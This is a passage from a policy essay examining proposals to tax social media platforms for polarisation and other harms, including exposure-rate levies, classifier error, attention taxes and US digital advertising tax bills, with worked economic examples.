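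The experiments measure how a feed changes its own user, but not how that user then treats a neighbour or what happens to a parliament whose members all try to get their posts shared. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to tax harm to outsiders.

Stray and colleagues expect the full effect to be larger than the one they measured, because less polarised users would share less polarising posts, creators would adapt to the new ranking, and the change would also reach phones, which their extension could not. That is plausible but not certain. If a tax made Facebook much smaller, people would get their political information elsewhere, and the replacement might be worse.

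Surveys taken before and after a platform changes its ranking for everyone capture some of these wider effects. Italian polls from before and after Facebook's 2018 change imply an effect on affective polarisation about four times as large as the estimates from deactivation studies. People influencing one another could explain the difference, but so could that year's election. The Italian estimate also comes from comparing people who followed politics online with those who did not, so it leaves out any harm the two groups shared.

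The length of the experiments is a further limitation. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so their six-month experiment probably captured the settled effect. That may be true of habits on the platform, but the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party loyalties could take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows.

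### What a calmer feed costs the platform

The same experiments give a rough estimate of the abatement cost, since most of them recorded how much people used the platform.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Affective polarisation | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down on X | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Average of five new rankings | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |
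| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off on X | No significant change | −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | No significant change | Substantially less time |

A chronological feed looks like a poor way for Facebook and Instagram to reduce polarisation, since it made users much less active without measurably reducing polarisation. Targeted reranking seems to reduce it more, with a smaller loss of activity.

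That cost may not be zero, even where an experiment found no significant change. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but a real drop of that size, about a sixth, would concern any platform.

The increase in time on X is more surprising. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform has not necessarily found the ranking that holds people longest. If X has not, it could make its feed calmer and gain from it, and would need information more than a tax. But one of the five rankings reduced time on X, and users reported slightly worse experiences on average, by 0.038 SD. Time on a computer also does not capture phone use, advertising prices or the cost of running a language model on every post.

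### Putting a price on hostility

To convert these effects into a tax, a government would need to know what less hostility is worth. Let *p* be the number of dollars the average person would pay each year to make the country's average thermometer gap one degree smaller. If one user's gap shrinks by a degree in a country of *N* people, the national average falls by 1/*N* of a degree, which is worth *p*/*N* dollars a year to the average person. Across all *N* people that adds up to *p* dollars, so making one user a degree more hostile does *p* dollars of damage a year.

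A government could compare *p* with the cost of a calmer feed. Someone who used both Facebook and Reddit would have spent 0.57 fewer minutes a day on them under the new rankings, or about 3.5 fewer hours a year. If the companies earned 50 cents an hour, an invented figure, they would lose $1.73 a year on that person for a reduction of 1.5 degrees, or about $1.15 per degree. The new rankings would be worth adopting if *p* were above $1.15, even if nobody knew its exact value. If the true reduction were only a quarter as large, *p* would have to exceed about $4.60.

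The simplest way to estimate *p* is to ask people how much they value a one-degree reduction in national hostility. But nobody can sell them that reduction, so their answers would have no consequences, unlike the answers about giving up TikTok. They might well name the same sum for one degree as for five.

An alternative is to add up and price the consequences of hostility, such as political violence or blocked legislation. This requires knowing that colder feelings, as measured by the thermometer, cause these things, which researchers dispute. Stray and colleagues changed thermometer readings without measurably changing support for violence. *p* might be close to zero if a one-degree change has no further effects, but it could be very large if that change slightly raises the chance of a breakdown in democratic government, so careful estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

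The studies also use different measures. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5-degree figure refers to the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. That gap shrank partly because people became cooler towards their own party, which is not obviously a benefit. Researchers often convert such results into years of rising polarisation, but the conversion depends on the measure. At the usual rate of 0.6 degrees a year, the new rankings reversed two and a half years of growth. The same experiment's index fell by 0.027 SD, which is only about 1.3 years of growth at the rate of 0.021 SD a year that Allcott and colleagues cite.

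Economists have had more success in pricing the existence of a platform. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) defines a "product market trap" as a product whose active users would prefer it not to exist. In the paper's campus experiment, TikTok users wanted $55 to leave the platform on their own, but only $39 if the researchers were asking other students to leave too. Among users who wished the platform gone, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The researchers found no such trap for a maps app, which only 5% of respondents wanted to be rid of.

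This helps explain why platforms can look so valuable in other research. Standard measures of what access is worth to users assume that everyone else's use stays the same, so they count relief from being left out as a benefit, even though the platform creates that problem. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't use it. They mention that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and that X blocks them from seeing full threads.

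Much of the benefit of using Facebook is still real. People who left it before the 2020 election knew less about recent news, by 0.098 SD, and took part less in politics, mainly in online activities. But Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025) found in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* that leaving Facebook improved an index of users' emotional state by 0.060 SD. That gain goes to the user, so it counts towards correcting an internality.

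The campus figures cannot supply the missing monetary estimate of the harm from polarisation. Switching off TikTok at one university would not change the country's politics, so students had little reason to include political harm in their answers. The figures could support a tax on each user, but platforms with calm feeds would pay the same rate as those with hostile feeds.

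## Taxing harm directly: exposure rates, screen time and polarisation scores

Several researchers have proposed taxing platforms on a measure of harm instead of charging a flat amount per user. The tax could be based on the share of views that go to harmful posts, the time users spend on the platform, or the polarisation it causes. Whether such a tax would work depends on how well the harm can be measured and how platforms respond to the tax.

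### The Digital Harm Levy

*Why the under-16 social media ban needs a price tag* (Popa-Wyatt, 2026) proposes a levy that rises with a platform's Harmful Content Exposure Rate. This is the share of all impressions (appearances of a post on someone's screen) that fall into harmful categories. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, would define the categories, and independent auditors would calculate the rate from anonymised platform data. Platforms would pay nothing for the first twelve months of reporting. The levy targets harmful but lawful content, and a company could reduce its bill by ranking such posts lower, without deleting any.

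Popa-Wyatt's *Response to Ofcom Consultation* gives the example of a tax on advertising revenue, with the tax rate set at 50 times the exposure rate. A platform with 0.1% harmful exposure would pay 5% of its advertising revenue, and one with 1% would pay half. An average tax rate of 10% would raise about £2.7 billion a year in the UK.

This formula amounts to a charge on each harmful view. If a platform earns an average of 1p per view, it pays 50p for every harmful one. It would therefore lose money by showing a harmful post, unless the post kept someone scrolling for dozens of extra views. The multiplier of 50 is meant to be large enough to change behaviour and is not based on an estimate of the damage.

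The formula also has a loophole because it uses a share. If a platform doubled its total views by adding harmless clips without advertising, its exposure rate and its tax would halve, although just as many people would see harmful posts.

The British government has shown little interest so far. Asked about the proposal, it pointed to the fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue that Ofcom can already impose under the Online Safety Act (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2024). Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh, in *‘Polluter Pays’*, object that fines on technology companies come after the harm and are rare enough for the companies to absorb.

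### What an exposure rate measures

In Tech Policy Press, Popa-Wyatt argues that the levy is technically feasible because platforms already calculate similar figures. The closest public example is YouTube's Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules. YouTube estimates this share by having reviewers judge a sample of viewed videos. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reports a rate of 0.16–0.18% in late 2020, down by over 70% since 2017.

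The comparison shows that sampling works, but YouTube's reviewers have an easier task than the levy's auditors would. They apply the company's own rules to videos it should have removed, whereas the auditors would judge content that is allowed to stay up. YouTube's figure also leaves out spam and livestreams.

Even for material that breaks clear rules, the measured rate depends heavily on the reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put nudity and sexual activity at 0.09–0.11% of Instagram views, up from 0.06–0.07%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. With Popa-Wyatt's multiplier, the rise would have increased the tax from about 3% of advertising revenue to about 5%, even if users saw the same things. YouTube publishes a margin of error with its rate, but it doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

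Taxing a company on its own definitions would also punish it for being strict. When YouTube tightened its rules on gambling in early 2025, its change log recorded a slight increase in the Violative View Rate. Google's *Transparency Report* states that the rate will rise whenever the rules expand to cover a new type of content. Popa-Wyatt's proposal avoids this problem by having Ofcom set the definitions.

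The auditors also need to be independent. Google hired the statistician who reviewed YouTube's method and called it "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021). The method may well be sensible, but nobody's tax bill depended on the review. If platforms chose and paid their content auditors, as companies usually do with financial auditors, a strict auditor might lose clients.

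### What happens when the classifier makes mistakes

Platforms show too many posts for people to check them all, so an auditor might use a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. Suppose that 4% of views on a platform are views of harmful posts, and that the classifier catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

Out of 10,000 views, 400 are harmful. The classifier flags 320 of these and 480 of the 9,600 harmless views, 800 in all. The measured rate is therefore 8%, twice the true rate, and 60% of the taxed views are harmless. These harmless views might include a news report about a stabbing, or a former patient's account of recovering from anorexia.

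False flags matter even more when the harm is rare. If only 0.1% of views were harmful, the same classifier would report a rate of about 5%, and 98% of the views it flagged would be harmless.

An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the total. Subtracting 5 percentage points from the measured 8% leaves 3%, and dividing by 0.75 (the difference between the 80% and 5% flagging rates) gives the true 4%. But the platform still saves tax by burying the news report, because replacing a flagged view with an unflagged one lowers the corrected estimate by 1.33 harmful views, whether or not the flagged view was harmful.

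If the platform can predict what the classifier will flag and replaces all 800 flagged views, the result depends on what it shows instead.

| Out of 10,000 views | Before the levy | Replacements are typical unflagged posts | Half the replacements are harmful posts the classifier misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful but missed | 80 | 87 | 480 |
| Harmless but flagged | 480 | 0 | 0 |
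| Harmless and unflagged | 9,120 | 9,913 | 9,520 |
| Measured rate | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| True rate | 4% | 0.9% | 4.8% |

If the replacements are typical, the levy removes 78% of the harm, a very good result even after counting the harmless posts it suppresses. But a system that maximises engagement does not choose typical posts. If harmful posts hold attention, as Popa-Wyatt argues, the system will tend to promote the ones that the classifier misses, even if nobody at the company intends it, because they bring in engagement and are not taxed. Users would also learn which coded insults still reach a large audience.

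Harm increases if more than 40% of the replacements (320 of 800) are harmful posts that the classifier misses. That is a large share, so the levy would probably reduce harm at first, but the reduction would shrink as posters adapted.

Auditors could make this harder. They should be suspicious of a measured rate of zero, since a classifier that flags 5% of harmless views should produce a rate of at least 5%. They could also have people review a fresh random sample of views, as YouTube does, so that the platform had no fixed program to train its ranking against. The platform could still exploit any gap between Ofcom's written categories and the harm they are meant to cover.

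### Paying only for what someone can measure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this does serious damage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study an employer whose worker divides effort between several tasks. The employer can measure the results of only some tasks, and more effort on one task makes effort on the others harder for the worker. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, as when a teacher who is paid for test scores stops encouraging curiosity. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if part of the output can be measured well.

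The size of the tax follows from the same reasoning. Let *d* be the damage from one harmful view, *a* the share of flagged views that are harmful, and *s* the share of their replacements that are harmful but not flagged. Replacing one flagged view then prevents damage of (*a* − *s*)·*d* on average, so the tax on each flagged view should be roughly that amount. In the example, *a* is 0.4 and, with typical replacements, *s* is about 0.01, so the tax should be about 39% of the damage from a harmful view. If *s* exceeds 0.4, there should be no tax.

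The economists assume that a worker on a fixed wage will do a reasonable amount of every task, because the wage doesn't favour any of them. This assumption fits platforms badly, because a platform without a levy still earns advertising money from engagement. Weakening that reward might therefore work better than adding a charge for harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an optimiser drives whatever its objective omits to the lowest possible level. This applies here too, because a levy adds only detected harm to the platform's calculation. They also prove a stronger result, that optimising a fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough and that gains elsewhere cannot make up for the loss indefinitely. Both results assume optimisation without limit.

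They also find that people can benefit from the machine if they keep changing its objective in response to what it does. For the levy, this would mean revising the categories whenever platforms found a way around them. A regulator that consults for a year before each revision would struggle to keep up, because engineers can change the software in a day.

### A tax on captured time

Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, propose taxing attention, which is much easier to count than harm. They adapt a 2022 formula by Carnovale and Ramirez. If user *i* spends *x*ᵢ minutes on a platform and the first *m* minutes are exempt, the platform owes

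T = Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ − *m*), summed over all users with *x*ᵢ above *m*

where *f* grows with the excess time. Carnovale and Ramirez would set *f* in proportion to what a platform earns from additional time, since they think the damage to mental health is too hard to price. Belgroun and colleagues add a similar charge for sending a user more than a certain number of notifications.

Suppose a platform earns 1 cent for each minute a user stays, and a tax takes everything it earns from her after the first 60 minutes each day. If she stays for 100 minutes, the platform earns 100 cents and pays 40 in tax. It gains nothing from keeping her past the first hour, so it has no reason to send a notification to bring her back later that day. But it has more reason to fill that hour with advertisements, or with whatever reliably brings her back the next day.

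The company could also split its service into two apps. If each app had its own exemption and a user spent 50 minutes on each, the company would owe nothing. Belgroun and colleagues recognise this problem, though they report Carnovale and Ramirez's view that even a split might help, because changing apps gives people a natural moment to stop. They also warn that exempting smaller platforms to avoid strengthening the largest companies would leave some very manipulative apps untaxed.

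A tax on long sessions is much better suited to curbing overuse, such as a student still watching at midnight, than to reducing polarisation, because the platform pays the same tax on an hour of insults as on an hour-long chemistry lesson. Even leaving Facebook altogether made little difference to affective polarisation in the 2020 experiment, so trimming the longest sessions would presumably have less effect.

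### A tax on division

Build Up, a peacebuilding organisation, has proposed taxing polarisation more directly. Puig (2023), in *Societal Divides as a Taxable Negative Externality of Digital Platforms*, argues that companies profit from engagement rather than from division itself, but that reducing the division that comes with engagement is expensive. A tax would give them a reason to pay for it.

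In ICTworks' *Negative Externalities of Digital Platforms Should Be Taxed* (2023), Puig describes a tax based on a platform's "polarization footprint", which would measure patterns in what people see, share and say to one another across the whole platform, without judging individual posts. Puig recommends pilot studies to develop the measure and accepts that it may prove unworkable.

Much would depend on how the footprint was measured. If it were the share of replies between political opponents that are hostile, a platform could reduce it by keeping opponents from replying to each other at all. A national survey of hostility would be harder to manipulate, but could not show how much each company had contributed. If the companies split the tax, each would pay for only part of the hostility it added, and also for hostility with other causes, such as an election campaign.

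Puig's main fallback is a tax on the databases behind recommender systems, at a rate that rises with the size of the database. But Puig acknowledges that personal data also helps people find things they value. A platform can also rank posts divisively with very little personal data. In the model by Germano and colleagues, counting clicks and highlights is enough to bring extreme posts to the top. Puig also considered taxing data centres and the trade in personal data, and found these even less suitable.

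*Misinformation as Information Pollution* (Kazemi and Mihalcea, 2023), an early proposal for a harm levy, avoids having to put a price on the damage. It suggests that a government choose a target for reducing misinformation and set the tax to reach it, as some economists recommend for carbon. A government taxing polarisation this way would decide how much to reduce hostility without estimating what the reduction is worth. It would still need to measure progress, and the paper deliberately leaves "misinformation" undefined. The paper proposes counting only false stories that pass some threshold of engagement, which keeps the work manageable for fact-checkers. A platform could respond by spreading ten versions of a story, each just below the threshold.

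### Why a similar tax worked on sugar

One of Popa-Wyatt's preferred precedents is the UK's Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which the government announced in 2016 and introduced in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers initially paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams, and 24 pence a litre on drinks with 8 grams or more. The higher rate came to about 8 pence on a standard 330-millilitre can.

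Companies changed their recipes, many of them before the levy began. Peter Scarborough and colleagues at Oxford found that by February 2019 only 15% of the drinks they studied were above the 5-gram threshold; they estimated that 49% would have been without the levy. A later study of household purchases by David Pell and colleagues found that a year after the levy began, families were buying about 10% less sugar in soft drinks, although the volume of soft drinks they bought had not fallen.

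The levy worked largely because sugar is easy to measure. A laboratory can cheaply test one bottle to learn the sugar content of the whole batch, and other laboratories will get the same result. Harm from a feed is harder to measure because every user sees a different feed, it changes by the minute, and honest reviewers may disagree about whether a post is harmful.

Avoiding the sugar levy was also mostly good for the public. A manufacturer that cut a drink's sugar from 10 grams to 4.9 was clearly aiming at the threshold, but the drink then contained less than half as much sugar. The manufacturer might add artificial sweetener, which has its own critics, but it could not add sugar that the laboratory failed to detect. A platform taxed on harm, however, can promote harmful posts that the classifier misses.

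Sweeteners let soft-drink companies remove sugar without losing most of their customers, and the reranking experiments suggest that platforms could similarly remove some hostility from feeds without losing much use. The levy's main problem is therefore measuring what it taxes, more than the cost to companies of responding to it. The Solferino model of a tax on the amplification of hate speech leaves out this problem by assuming that the government can observe amplification exactly.

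### Who decides what counts as harmful

People disagree bitterly about which lawful opinions do harm, but not about what a gram of sugar is. The Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, told a parliamentary inquiry into social media that its questions about misinformation rested on assumptions that were neither neutral nor well supported by evidence. The same objection would apply to a list of taxable harms. With a multiplier of 50, adding a category that covered 0.2% of views would cost a platform another 10% of its advertising revenue, so whoever wrote the list would have great influence over what people saw, even if they banned no posts.

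Popa-Wyatt replies that the levy does not restrict speech, because people could still post whatever the law allows and the platform would pay only for amplifying it. This distinction is somewhat persuasive, since nobody has a right to have a company promote their posts to millions of strangers.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, an essay by a former Google lawyer, explains why the distinction would matter little in an American court. A private company may choose which posts to promote, but US courts judge a law that limits the reach of particular speech as strictly as one that bans it. The essay also warns that companies under legal pressure suppress lawful posts to protect themselves. The 480 harmless views that the platform removes in the classifier example result from this kind of caution.

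The proposed measure also counts every harmful impression, including those the platform did not amplify, such as a friend's post that would have appeared in a chronological feed. A levy would fit Popa-Wyatt's reply better if it taxed only the difference between a platform's exposure rate and the rate its users would see in a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues made a similar comparison on Twitter. Such a levy would not charge platforms for what people choose to follow, though officials would still have to decide what was harmful.

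That decision is especially difficult for polarisation. The existing British categories that Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh mention include intimate images shared without consent, dangerous challenges and instructions for violence. A levy could eliminate all of this content without reducing political hostility. To tax political hostility as well, Ofcom would have to classify contempt for a party's supporters as a harm. Piccardi and colleagues showed on X that software can already detect such posts, but the regulator would be taxing political speech, some of it aimed at the government.

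The Knight essay considers rules that ignore content more promising, such as a numerical limit on how fast any post can spread. A tax on screen time also avoids the need to judge what people were watching. But a limit on spread would slow flood warnings too, and a tax on screen time would charge little for a short session of vicious posts.

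## Advertising taxes designed to change the business model

Platforms rank posts to maximise engagement because advertisers pay for attention, so a government could tax advertising revenue without having to define a harmful post or measure hostility. Economists and members of Congress have proposed such taxes, with top rates of 50% or more. The economists hope companies will avoid the tax by finding other sources of revenue.

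### Four proposals

Paul Romer, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, made the first of these proposals in *A Tax That Could Fix Big Tech* (Romer, 2019). He argues that Facebook and Google profit by eroding the shared values on which democracy depends. He proposes taxing revenue from targeted advertising, with higher rates for larger companies. A company could avoid the tax by selling ad-free subscriptions.

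Romer worked out the rates in 2021. A company would pay nothing on its first $5 billion of US digital advertising revenue each year, 5% on the next slice, and more than 70% on anything above $60 billion. With revenue of $60 billion, it would owe about $22 billion. It could save all of that by no longer selling advertising, or $12 billion by splitting into two equal companies, which would owe $5 billion each. Romer chose the high top rate to encourage splitting. If a schedule with a top rate of 50% raised about the same $22 billion, splitting would save only $7.5 billion.

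He taxes revenue instead of profit because companies can shift profit to low-tax countries by reporting their costs elsewhere, whereas an advertisement is shown to a viewer in a known place.

In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson proposed a simpler tax, a flat 50% on annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million. They see little point in splitting companies up, because if Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram became separate firms with the same business model, they would have much the same effects on mental health, misinformation and extremism. Their tax would not exempt publishers, because they also want to discourage newspapers from manipulating readers.

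Two Democrats have since written bills. Representative Jake Auchincloss introduced the *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would tax a company's US digital advertising receipts above $2.5 billion at 50%, including those from search advertisements. The money would go in equal parts to local journalism, one-on-one tutoring and vocational education.

The advertising tax in Senator Chris Murphy's In Real Life (IRL) Act would exempt the first $500 million and charge 50% above $10 billion, with lower rates in between (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy Introduces Landmark IRL Act Proposal To Combat Social Isolation*, 2026). According to MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Social Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), the rates would range from 10% to 50%, and a platform would owe the tax only if it used automated systems to promote content based on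 users' personal data. The proceeds would pay for parks, libraries, sports programmes and other places where neighbours meet.

The House referred Auchincloss's bill to two committees on the day he introduced it, 1 December 2025. Murphy announced his on 24 September 2026. Congress has passed neither bill, and each will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

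| Proposal | Rate | Tax-free revenue | Main aim | How to avoid the tax | Tax on $60 billion of ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romer | 5% to over 70% | $5 billion | Reduce the largest platforms' political power | Sell subscriptions, or split up | $22 billion |
| Acemoglu and Johnson | 50% | $500 million | End reliance on advertising | Sell subscriptions | $29.75 billion |
| Auchincloss | 50% | $2.5 billion | Fund education and local news | Earn money without advertising | $28.75 billion |
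| Murphy | 10% to 50% | $500 million | Fund places to meet, and reduce isolation | Stop personalised recommendation, or split up | $26–30 billion |

### Why the feed can stay the same

The invented platform, which earns 10*w* − 0.5*w*² from a ranking weight of *w*, kept *w* at 10 when the government took 48% of its profit. A tax on advertising revenue works the same way if the platform has no other income and no costs. At rate *t*, the tax leaves it with

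(1 − *t*)·(10*w* − 0.5*w*²)

A small increase in *w* now adds (1 − *t*)·(10 − *w*), which still reaches zero at *w* = 10 for any tax rate below 100%. A 50% tax therefore costs the platform 25 but doesn't change the feed.

The tax can still make the platform abandon advertising. Suppose it could earn 30 from subscriptions. Advertising leaves it 50·(1 − *t*) after tax, which falls below 30 once the rate passes 40%. The platform would then drop advertising completely, but any lower rate would change nothing. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) uses the same condition in a more detailed model, where a platform chooses advertising only if it is more profitable than subscriptions. The 10% tax on targeted advertising that Illinois adopted this year, described in MultiState's *2026 State Effective Dates*, would raise money from this hypothetical platform without changing its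 feed or business model.

Because part of the revenue is exempt, a company's decision to switch depends on its average tax rate. If real companies could also earn 60% as much from subscriptions as from advertising, they would switch once the average rate passed 40%. That would happen above $2.5 billion in advertising revenue under the Acemoglu–Johnson tax and above $12.5 billion under the Auchincloss tax. Under Romer's schedule, a company with $60 billion in advertising revenue would pay an average of about 37%, so it would keep its advertising.

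It might then split in two to save $12 billion. Romer worries most about the power of a single owner, which splitting might well reduce. But each half would still choose *w* = 10, so the feeds would be as provocative as before. Each would also have even less reason to sell subscriptions, because its average tax rate would be only 17%.

Romer thinks a tax of $22 billion a year could plausibly make Google or Facebook switch business models. He also points out that the tax would not destroy them, since it would return their net receipts from US advertising to roughly their 2018 level. But this suggests that they could afford to pay the tax and keep their current business model. When the economist Luigi Zingales objected in the Capitalisn’t episode *Why We Should Tax Digital Advertising* (2021) that the business model would survive the tax, Romer agreed and said that policymakers should be willing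 to proceed by trial and error.

A switch would also have to remove a lot of harm to be worthwhile. In the example, it reduces the platform's earnings from 50 to 30. Society's net gain was 10 before the tax, so the switch helps only if the subscription feed causes less than 20 in harm, under half the 40 caused by the feed it replaced.

### Costs that the tax ignores

Real platforms have costs, and none of the four proposals lets a company deduct them. This can change the feed in either direction.

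If each unit of *w* costs the platform 2, perhaps because provocative posts need more moderators, an untaxed platform stops at *w* = 8. A 50% tax halves the revenue the platform keeps from a further increase but leaves the cost unchanged, so the platform stops where 0.5·(10 − *w*) = 2, at *w* = 6. Here the tax does make the feed calmer, but the effect depends on the company's cost structure.

Now suppose that making the feed calmer costs money, because the platform has to run a language model on every post to find the hostile ones. If each unit taken off *w* costs 2, the untaxed platform chooses *w* = 12, and a 50% tax raises this to 14. The tax halves what the platform earns when a calmer feed keeps users from tiring of it, but the language model costs the same. Untaxed income that grows with engagement, such as commission on goods sold through the feed, also makes the tax raise *w*. Real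 platforms probably have costs of both kinds, and the tax's effect on the feed depends on which changes more with *w*.

A tax on amplification itself avoids this ambiguity. In Solferino's model, the platform amplifies hateful posts less as the tax rises, so the tax base shrinks, and beyond some rate revenue falls too.

The same conflict between changing behaviour and raising money affects the two bills. If every platform stopped doing what the tax discourages, there would be no money for the tutors in Auchincloss's bill or the parks in Murphy's. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this, since revenue is not their aim. A town that relied on the money for its library might not accept it as readily, and could end up lobbying against anything that threatened the platforms' advertising income.

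### A tax that ends when personalised recommendation ends

Companies could avoid Murphy's tax more cheaply, because a platform could keep its advertisements and free access if it stopped using personal data to recommend posts. If the invented platform could earn 40 that way, it would switch once the tax passed 20%, half the rate needed to make it switch to subscriptions. The change would also be easier to justify, since it would leave society better off if the harm fell below 30.

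Platforms would probably respond to the tax in different ways. In the feed experiments, a chronological feed reduced use of Facebook and Instagram far more than use of X, so Meta might prefer to pay the tax.

It is doubtful whether the switch would reduce hostility between parties, since only the reranked feeds in those experiments measurably did so, not the chronological ones. A platform that adopted a calmer ranking but still used personal data would owe as much tax as one with the most hostile feed in the country. The bill may do more to reduce isolation and compulsive use, which are Murphy's stated concerns.

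The exemption would also need careful wording. If it covered every feed that uses no personal data about the reader, platforms might escape the tax by replacing a personalised engagement ranking with a list of the posts that attracted the most reactions nationwide. That list could still favour extreme posts. Murphy's office says platforms could avoid the tax by turning off the "addictive algorithm" and gives a chronological feed as its example, which is a stricter test than avoiding personal data.

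Somebody would have to check that the algorithm was really off. Romer favoured a tax partly to avoid such supervision. On the podcast, he doubted that the civil service could pay enough to hire the necessary engineers. He also pointed to Boeing, which he said had persuaded Congress to cut the aviation regulator's budget and had ended up monitoring much of its own compliance. He conceded that companies might weaken the auditing of advertising revenue in a similar way, because only three or four firms would be affected. Inspecting a recommender system would be harder than checking invoices, and would involve the same companies.

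### Would a subscription feed do less harm?

Under the other three proposals, the obvious way for a platform to avoid the tax is to switch to subscriptions. An advertising platform earns more if a user stays for another hour, whereas a subscription platform receives the same monthly fee. Acemoglu and Johnson expect a subscription platform's income to depend on "sustained quality" rather than outrage.

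This is a good argument about the extra hour, but a subscription platform also has to keep its subscribers, and those with a strong habit are less likely to cancel. Many students in the campus experiment stayed only for fear of missing out, and a company could charge such users a fee as easily as it could show them advertisements.

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) formally supports the premise. In this model, a platform offers entertainment mixed with advertisements, and some users naively overestimate how informative the advertisements are. These users buy too much of the advertised product, which raises its price and hurts the users who were not fooled. Both groups are worse off under advertising than under subscriptions, and competition between platforms does not solve the problem, because digital advertisements weaken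 that competition.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax on digital advertisements can improve welfare. But the harm in their model comes from bad purchases and high prices, so their result doesn't show whether subscription feeds make people less hostile to one another. They also find that the welfare loss is greater when a platform can offer both advertising and subscriptions, because it can then sort naive and sophisticated users into different plans. A taxed platform might well add a paid plan and keep the free one, so a tax too weak to end advertising could encourage the arrangement with the lowest welfare in the model.

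*Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* suggests that some platforms would switch from advertising to subscriptions more readily than others. In its model, being free to moderate content makes subscriptions relatively more attractive if users care more about reading than posting. An advertising tax might therefore move a video app, where most people only watch, to subscriptions more easily than a discussion site.

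There is little evidence from real feeds on whether subscription funding reduces hostility. Romer cites Netflix, Duolingo, Substack and Microsoft as companies that people pay, and says subscription firms "do not turbocharge animosity". But Netflix and Duolingo are weak comparisons for social networks, since neither is mainly a place for strangers to argue about politics. A better test would randomly assign people to a social network that ranked posts to keep subscribers satisfied, and measure their hostility.

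An ad-free plan on an existing platform would be a poor substitute for that test if paying users got the same ranking as everyone else. The advertisements themselves do not seem to be the main problem for polarisation, since removing political ones in 2020 made no measurable difference.

### Small advertisers, poorer users and new companies

All four taxes exempt small platforms, but small businesses usually advertise on large ones, which may pass on the tax. ITEP, a US tax policy institute, expects advertising taxes to fall on some mix of advertisers, platforms and users, but considers the split unclear. Supporters tend to be more confident. In Route Fifty's *House lawmakers advance measure to tax digital advertising platforms* (2026), a campaigner for a Pennsylvania bill promises $500 million "without raising costs for working people".

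The example without costs supports the campaigner, because a platform that already charges the price that maximises its revenue gains nothing by charging more after the tax. But the tax doesn't change the feed in that example either. If the platform has costs that it cannot deduct from the taxed revenue, the tax can change both the feed and the price of advertising.

The bakery would lose more if the tax worked and the platform stopped selling advertisements. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that advertising is partly an arms race, with rivals spending money to cancel out one another's efforts. If all of them had to stop, each would lose less than if it stopped alone. This argument is persuasive for two famous cola brands but less so for a new bakery. Auchincloss's bill reserves money for a tax credit for small businesses that advertise in local news, but a further law would be needed to create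 the credit.

Subscriptions also exclude people who can't afford them. *You Will* (2021), an economic model fitted to US data, finds that digital advertising greatly benefits consumers by paying for free media, and that better-off consumers bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The best combination of taxes and subsidies yields a much smaller benefit than digital advertising does. That combination corrects only for too little free media and too many poorly aimed advertisements, so adding polarisation could change the comparison. For chatbots, *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that advertising can fund service for people who would get nothing useful if the company sold only subscriptions.

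Romer's list of successful subscription companies shows that many people will pay, but not that everyone can afford to. He also mentions Wikipedia, which runs on donations. Acemoglu and Johnson reply more convincingly that their tax would not apply to a company that, like Substack, gave away a limited service without advertisements and charged for a fuller one. A social network also has a reason to keep a free tier, since it becomes less useful to paying members if their poorer friends leave. The campus experiment complicates this objection too, because most nonusers and a third of users would have preferred a world without TikTok.

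Some critics worry that a tax would protect the largest companies by making it harder for new ones to grow. The exemptions address much of this concern by giving smaller companies a lower average rate. Under the Acemoglu–Johnson tax, a company with $1 billion of advertising revenue would pay 25% of it, while Meta would pay close to 50%. Romer's rising rates also discourage large companies from buying small ones, because a merger increases the total tax bill.

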